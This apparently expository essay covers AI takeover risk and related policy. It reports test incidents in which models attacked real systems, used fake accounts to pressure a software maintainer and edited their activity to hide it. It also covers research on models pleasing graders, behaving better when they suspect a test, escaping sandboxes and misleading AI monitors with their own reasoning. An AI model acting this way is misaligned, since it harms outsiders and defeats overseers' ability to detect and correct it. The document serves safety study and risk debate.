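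The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet and stopped its attack when it realised it wasn't, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it gained from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

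Anthropic at first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that nothing around it was real. But when researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Clearer evidence made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

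Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal anything.

The UK AISI had a similar incident in July, with stronger evidence of concealment. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as it normally did. Across two exercises it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, according to its report as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. But Callahan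 reports for the news site Forkast that when the submission came under public scrutiny, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this attack with a simulated internet. During long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

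With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

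This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He took some reassurance from a chatbot that refused, when he asked, to cure cancer by giving everyone tumours. The models in this experiment also gave good answers when asked, but then acted against those answers during a long task, so understanding what people want did not reliably determine what the models did.

Still, nothing here shows a wish for power. Mythos 5 collected accounts, passwords and access to other computers because they seemed useful for the exercise, and it didn't try to keep them for anything else. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, without the long-term goal that would make it a threat to everyone. The same recklessness could do much more harm in a far more capable system with a far larger task.

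Milder cases are more common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which models exploited a basic software flaw, worked around limits to reach restricted data, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In one case, researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out purchases, logging in and anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

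Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The police tip seems closer to carelessness. The model was told to produce an example of a task, and it did so but showed no sign of considering that detectives might read it.

### Learning to please the grader

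Training may explain some of this persistence. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training Karnofsky described, the rater is now often an automated grader. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, nobody can tell from that behaviour whether a model has learned to do what they intend or only what earns a reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could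 finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was already breaking promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Learning that honesty would score better changed its behaviour. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the versions also sided with the grader more as training went on, even on trivial matters such as the style of quotation marks.

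These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that OpenAI sold. The method also can't show why a model pursues the grader's approval. It might do so for its own sake, or to avoid being modified so that it could later act on some other goal. Both motives would produce the same figures. People who fear a takeover have the second kind of model in mind, and it would have no reason to behave once its supervisors lost the power to change it. But a model that pursued approval for its own sake would not be safe either, because it might try to take control of the grading.

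Anthropic researchers tested eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified recreation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of them attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained in conditions that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs. If flawed training tasks cause much of the problem, developers can fix the tasks. That is more hopeful than Omohundro's view that nearly any advanced AI would have such drives.

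### Better results and more suspicion

Newer models behave better in these tests. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In another Anthropic test, Mythos 5 tried to get out of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems, in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 tried in none.

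Recklessness fell between those models even though ability rose, which is some evidence against the view that more capable systems must be harder to control. Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to its training reduced the bias in tests.

But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models are also more aware that someone may be testing their alignment. Models that suspect a test generally don't attack, so a model's score can improve because it suspects tests more often, even if its conduct is otherwise unchanged.

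Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model breaks the rules in 40% of situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it suspects a test 10% of the time, researchers will measure a rule-breaking rate of about 36%. If a later version suspects a test 95% of the time but is otherwise identical, they will measure about 4%, even though it would be just as dangerous whenever it believed a situation was real. Nobody knows how much of the actual fall in measured rule-breaking has this cause.

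Models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 later achieved a perfect score on Anthropic's tests of such behaviour, according to Gulf News. But a passage quoted by Willison shows that Anthropic declined to publish its full results because the model had so often recognised the scenarios as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Claude Opus 5.5 and think this may be partly because it knew its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

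A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make bad results less reliable too. A model that thinks "someone is checking my behaviour" tends to behave well, but one that thinks "none of these people exist" may see no reason to hold back, and the harm it does then doesn't show that it would harm real people. In every run of Anthropic's simulation in which a model did severe harm, the model had correctly stated that at least some of what it saw was fake.

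Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its situation as a simulation. They have a good reason, since Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. Because models make this mistake in real settings, a harmful act in a simulation deserves more weight than a clean score from a model that has probably detected the test.

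### What these systems can do

The harm a reckless AI can do depends on its abilities, which have grown quickly, most visibly in computer security. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 and said it was too powerful to release widely in a secure way. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then attacked outside computers for five days.

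In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. But the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic found that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The attack on the software project in the UK AISI's exercise failed. Entering one firm's database also takes far less ability than overpowering a country, let alone every country.

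Skill at AI research matters because it affects how quickly every other ability grows. Lynch and colleagues note that people increasingly use leading models as autonomous coding and research agents in AI development. If those agents make research faster, the models they help to build could make it faster still, the process I. J. Good described.

Faster research would lead to an explosion only if each improvement in AI sped up the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making progress. But even doubling the pace would halve the time governments have to respond to a given advance. It would also make the sudden shifts of power that worry Goldstein more likely.

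### Would an AI still need people?

An AI that controlled every computer in the world would still depend on human industry. Its data centres would need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which millions of people in mines, factories and repair crews supply. If it killed those people, or if they stopped working, it would soon stop running. Today's models can fail at much smaller practical problems. During its real-world attack, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number but found none.

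Those who fear a takeover reply that an AI could get people to do physical work for it by earning money to hire them, deceiving them about whom they were working for, or threatening them. Mythos 5 got around its lack of a phone number by finding a free alternative, and it used fake accounts to pressure a man whose approval it needed. An AI that understood its dependence on people would also have good reason to wait. Companies are already trying to build robots that can do factory and repair work, because such robots would be profitable, so people may end that dependence themselves.

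An AI could take power while still depending on people, as kings have always depended on farmers. It could control the decisions that matter while people kept the power stations running. Refusing to work would threaten its control only if enough people refused at the same time.

Dependence on industry is thus a strong reason to doubt that anything like today's AI could suddenly wipe out humanity, but a weak reason to expect people to keep control for several decades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that showing an AI can cause severe disruption does not show that it can cause extinction, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some would probably adapt. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. A successful attack on one company's database is evidence for one early step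 in that explanation.

### Would rival AIs check one another?

Several companies have models of similar strength, and thousands of organisations use them. If one AI tried to seize control, others could detect the attack, repair the weaknesses it was exploiting and help people shut it down. Tarsney's analysis suggests that strong rivals would also weaken an AI's motive to seize control, since it would have little prospect of absolute power.

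The protection fails if one system gets far enough ahead of the others. A company that uses AI to speed up its research could turn a lead of a few months into a large advantage, though rivals that use AI the same way would also speed up.

Rival AIs might also cooperate against people. They could have more in common with each other than with their owners, and if they outnumbered the human workforce, their combined strength would matter more than the balance of power among them. There is little sign of this so far. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single model acting alone. In the closest case, Gemini secretly sabotaged an experiment on another model, but this happened in a fictional company and without any agreement between the two models.

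A more immediate weakness is that one AI can mislead another. Anthropic tested one of the AI monitors it uses to review its models' actions, based on Opus 4.8, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. Other monitors, which Anthropic had designed to block sandbox escapes as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. So AIs can check one another, but how well depends on what people build them to look for and whether they rely on the other AI's account of events.

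## How probable is an AI takeover, and can the estimates support policy?

Nobody can test in advance whether rival AIs would restrain one another, so most estimates of the probability of a takeover come from asking people what they expect. Most surveys have asked about human extinction, the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or several bad outcomes together, rather than about a takeover specifically, and the answers range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

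### Who gave which number

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the most elaborate exercise. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. Some were specialists in AI or another threat, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

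In autumn 2023 Katja Grace's project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, and the question itself may have influenced the answers. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that researchers rarely brought up extinction in a University College London survey that let them name their own concerns. But a researcher could leave extinction off a list of main concerns and still give it a 5% chance.

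The highest group figure comes from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, not just AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One respondent did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Nearly everyone who attends such a summit already believes the risk is serious, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

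The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed the newest panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

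| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes an outcome as bad as extinction | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

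The 2022 tournament also included the question about 10% of humanity. The specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' about 2%, so the range has barely changed in four years, although different people answered. The two groups agree more about smaller disasters. In 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, so superforecasters are not less worried about AI in general.

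Estimates of extinction will usually be lower than estimates of takeover, because an AI could take over without killing everyone. Greenblatt put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. If that is right, and AI could cause extinction only by taking over, the specialists' 3% chance of extinction implies a 12% chance of takeover, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 1.5%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a rare direct estimate of takeover in the comments on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, putting the chance at about 35% within ten years.

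Estimates by famous individuals get more attention than any survey. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, now gives a 10–20% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 30 years, according to JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026). The newsletter presents this as a drop from about 50% in 2023, but the earlier figure was for AI "taking over", with no stated deadline, so Hinton could consistently hold both views. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) still lists him at about 50%, with Yann LeCun at 0% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%.

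In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This estimate is more pessimistic than it looks beside the others, because it covers only the worst outcome and the shortest period. If a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, Hubinger's figure would require a chance of takeover above 40% in the same decade. So Hubinger either thinks a takeover is that likely or expects one to be deadlier than Greenblatt does.

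### How the 2022 forecasters have done

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both superforecasters and specialists badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

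This is only a weak reason to trust the specialists on extinction as well, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered energy, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. The most and least accurate participants did not differ noticeably in their views about the risks to humanity by 2100. Most individual forecasters did worse than they would have by simply extrapolating recent trends.

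The mistakes about AI do give superforecasters a reason to reconsider, because a forecast of extinction depends on both how far AI will progress and what it will then do. Suppose a superforecaster gave a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to kill everyone would exist by 2100, and a 4% chance that it would do so if it existed. The overall chance would be 0.4%. If fast progress convinced them that such AI was certain to arrive, their estimate would rise to 4%. It could rise further only if they also changed their mind about what the AI would do, and AI's success at mathematics is weak evidence about that.

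### Four ways to survive

Instead of asking for one number, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025) break the question into parts. Carlsmith had multiplied the chances of the steps that lead to disaster. Cappelen and his co-authors list the ways in which humanity might escape, and multiply the chances that each one fails:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
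- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

The method is meant to divide the burden of proof. A story in which AI kills everyone sounds speculative, but so does one in which every country agrees to a ban and keeps to it. Someone who is sure that humanity will be fine has to say which of the four will work.

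As in Carlsmith's argument, each figure is conditional on the ones before it. The authors' samples give these results:

| Outlook | Technical plateau fails | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
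| Trusts a ban most | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of failure at each stage is nine times the optimist's, so after four stages their results differ by a factor of 6,561. Moderate disagreements about each stage can therefore produce enormous disagreement about the overall risk. The paper still concludes that the danger is at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves us would have to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work in the remaining cases to keep the total below 5%.

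These estimates cover outcomes slightly different from takeover: extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out a future in which AIs govern but people run their own lives. They also cover the next few thousand years, so the 5% estimate does not conflict with a much lower figure for this century.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, objects that the list of ways to survive may be incomplete. For example, humanity might survive only because misaligned AIs kept one another in check, which hardly counts as oversight, since people may not be detecting or disabling anything. Leaving out ways to survive makes the danger look too large, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound. He would use it alongside Carlsmith's method, which leaves out ways to be destroyed and so gives a lower bound.

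Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They say that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, you will probably have covered the real one. This analogy offers only limited reassurance, because people have long experience of parties and none of living alongside superintelligence. Adding a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance of failure, would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. Carlsmith warned about his own premises that a longer list tends to give a lower total.

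Other critics question the inputs. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, points out that powerful countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but that this alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. The authors reply that countries deter one another, whereas people could not deter a vastly stronger AI. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone who starts from ignorance should arrive at a higher figure than the method first suggests, because of how the layers of protection are related.

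Such a relationship could change the total. For example, someone might think that oversight usually has a 50% chance of working, but only a 10% chance against an AI whose alignment failed because it learned to deceive its makers. If alignment would fail through deception, the moderate optimist's total rises from 6% to 11%.

### Which beliefs drive the spread

Different values are not the main reason LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. It uses language models to split each guest's argument into premises, then compares optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, about 40% of these first disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values.

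LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, both consider extinction unacceptable. They differ on how fast the danger would arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking attacks by other AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy says that nobody gets a second chance after extinction, and compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

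Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. But a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), points to similar questions. The experts' beliefs tended to cluster. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the risk. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want more caution. Safety researchers' average agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI was 1.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9 for academics.

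Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Of all the experts he surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. He suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the lack of worry. But worry may also lead people to read about the subject, and some unworried experts may know the arguments well and find them weak. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the averages for that group are rough.

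Evidence has so far done little to reduce the disagreement, though in principle it could if people disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers brought 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants together for two more months of discussion, and the two sides still disagreed widely. The evidence that would resolve the disagreement, such as whether people can correct a system much more capable than themselves, may not exist until someone builds such a system.

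### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose estimate would justify such limits therefore has to show what it is based on. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to do this and conclude that none works for AI.

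The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or control it.

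A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can calculate the chance of a huge one. There is no such theory for AI takeover. Multiplying probabilities does not provide one, because each probability is itself a judgement.

The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have been right before, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record is almost no evidence of how well someone judges very rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, that forecaster overstates its probability by a factor of 10,000, yet it would take a very long time for their scores to reveal the error.

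If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events, under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, the exaggeration worsens the score by only about a hundredth of a point. Averaged over all events, the better forecaster leads by about 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck moves each score by about 0.3 points, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Telling the two apart therefore takes on the order of 100 million forecasts, or about a trillion under another common rule.

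Also, nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true. The 2022 tournament dealt with this by rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers, which works only if careful thought moves people towards the truth and not just towards the consensus.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some scoring rules encourage high answers by penalizing forecasters far more for calling a disaster impossible than for exaggerating its chances. This last point is weaker, because a forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 50 does best by reporting the average, about 1%. That average is also the right figure for deciding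 how much a precaution is worth.

Even an accurate estimate can mislead, because people interpret the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own estimate of 15% optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

### Doubt in both directions

Defenders of forecasting reply that anyone with a view on AI policy already relies on probabilities, and that words such as "unlikely" and "negligible" only make them vague, since people use the same word for very different chances. They also point to successes in cases without an obvious reference class. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, when some newspapers were still explaining why it would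 not. Russia invaded on 24 February.

But wars are common enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of that kind. They also support forecasting AI's progress and its effects on the economy. The defenders hope to use such forecasts to learn whose views on extinction deserve trust. So far the tournament's results count against this hope, since accuracy on short-range questions was not associated with any particular view of the long-range danger.

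A better reply is that governments have to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986. They had no large trials and had to rely on their judgement, but launching was as much a decision as waiting. A government that leaves AI companies alone is also making a choice based on a guess about the danger.

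Uncertainty also undermines confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but as one reader of their essay pointed out, they have no reference class for that claim either. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that philosophers who dismiss the danger must either be confident that it is negligible or think it right to ignore a danger that is not negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who has to persuade whom, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

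Giving a range may be more honest than giving a single figure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and you have no basis for choosing a number in between. AI risk is even harder to estimate, because nobody has seen any side of the die for certain. The estimates can still support a modest conclusion, that the danger should not be dismissed lightly. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one chance in 260 of human extinction, and anyone who treats the danger as negligible has to be confident that this figure is far too high. But the estimates cannot support a policy that would be right if the risk were 10% and wrong if it were 1%.

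Governments also need to know how much a particular law would change the risk, which most surveys don't estimate. A forecaster may give a low estimate of the risk because they expect governments to step in. Some of the 2026 panel did so, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a government took their low estimate as a reason to do nothing, the assumption behind the estimate would be false.

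The panel's two forecasts, 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, come closest to answering that. But the experts were comparing two ways the world might turn out, and progress might be slow simply because the science is hard, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of deliberately slowing AI down. If one country slowed its own companies by law while others raced ahead, the risk might fall by much less than eight percentage points.

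## How should a government act on a grave danger of unknown probability?

A government that cannot tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10% still has to decide how much to give up for safety. It could act on the worst forecast, weigh costs against benefits using its best guess at the probability, or look for measures that make sense whatever the probability. These approaches can lead to very different policies on AI, even among people who agree about the danger.

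### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for letting fear guide policy in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that technology had given people power over the whole future of humanity, but their ability to predict its effects lagged far behind. When great benefits and ruin are both credible, he thought, people should give more weight to the forecast of ruin. In his view, they may take many risks but may never gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books), especially not merely to make life better.

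Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear", meaning that fear can help us discover something. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains that we recognise what matters to us when we see that it is at stake. Someone who has never asked why they value freedom might find out by picturing the town in Jack Williamson's story, where robots keep everyone safe and leave them nothing to do. Jonas also wrote that people "ought" to fear for future generations. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) argues that by "ought" he meant something stronger than that such fear would be fitting or useful.

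Fear of this kind can help us see what we would lose, but not how likely we are to lose it. We can learn the same lesson about freedom from Williamson's story whether or not anyone could build his robots. Jonas's rule also needs a test for when a forecast of ruin is credible enough to count, because people can imagine a disaster for almost any technology.

Critics charge that the rule invites authoritarian government. Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices that survival might require, and suggested that a well-meaning tyranny might do better. He also suggested that rulers might have to tell a "noble lie", a falsehood for the public good. His defenders reply that he wrote about tyranny to arouse fear, so that people would change willingly while they still could.

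That may be right about what Jonas intended, but a ruler could still use his argument as an excuse, since almost any restriction looks small beside the end of humanity. The best answer to such a ruler is Jonas's own rule, which protects humanity's "essence" as well as its existence. A permanent tyranny would put that essence at stake too, even if it prevented an AI takeover.

### When precaution rules out every option

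Jonas's book helped inspire the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of proof of a serious harm is no reason to delay guarding against it. Few people object to this weak form. People lock their doors, for example, without proof that a burglar is coming. A stronger form forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that allows superintelligence risks a takeover, but one that bans it risks leaving the work to a less careful country or losing a cure for the next pandemic. Nobody can show that either choice is safe, so the principle, applied consistently, rules out both.

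Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* describes two of his explanations. Many people assume that natural things are safer than new technology, although tobacco is natural and kills people. People also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they give more weight to the harm a technology might do than to the good they would miss without it.

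He also warns of probability neglect, in which people who feel strongly about an outcome give little thought to how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. But they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Extinction is far more frightening than an electric shock, so voters might demand much the same laws whether its probability was one in ten or one in a million. Probability neglect can also make people complacent, since someone who feels no fear of AI may treat a 3% chance of extinction as zero.

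### The least bad worst case

A government could ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. This rule, called maximin, works badly in daily life. The worst thing that can happen on the way to a job interview is a fatal accident, so a person who followed maximin would stay at home and miss the interview.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, thinks the maximin rule would generally make people worse off but finds it attractive under certain conditions. One is that the worst case is very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then also favour eliminating it. Another is Knightian uncertainty, which *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein, 2024) defines as being unable to assign probabilities to outcomes one can imagine. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, he therefore keeps a narrower rule for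 catastrophes. If regulators can't say how likely a catastrophe is, they may aim to eliminate the worst case, as long as they account for the costs and new dangers of doing so. An essay in Lawfare makes a similar argument about AI, on the grounds that the risk of catastrophe is too large to dismiss but too uncertain to quantify.

AI only partly fits this description. Sunstein notes that regulators sometimes know a range, for example that a risk is above 1% and below 10%. Anyone who accepts such a range for AI can use it in calculations and has less need of maximin. AI's potential benefits are also enormous, and Sunstein warns against eliminating a worst case if that also eliminates the chance of a "miracle".

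Maximin also struggles to compare policies because extinction is the worst outcome under nearly all of them. If a government bans superintelligence, a secret laboratory might still build one that kills everyone. The worst case is the same with or without the ban, so maximin can't favour the ban, even if the ban makes extinction a hundred times less likely. To compare the two options, the government needs at least a rough idea of how much the ban would lower the probability of extinction.

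### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

American regulators already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,410 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million as the US health department's central figure for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million.

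The US population was 341.8 million in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Suppose that a policy lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, say from 3% to 2.9%:

341.8 million people × 0.001 × $14.1 million ≈ $4.8 trillion

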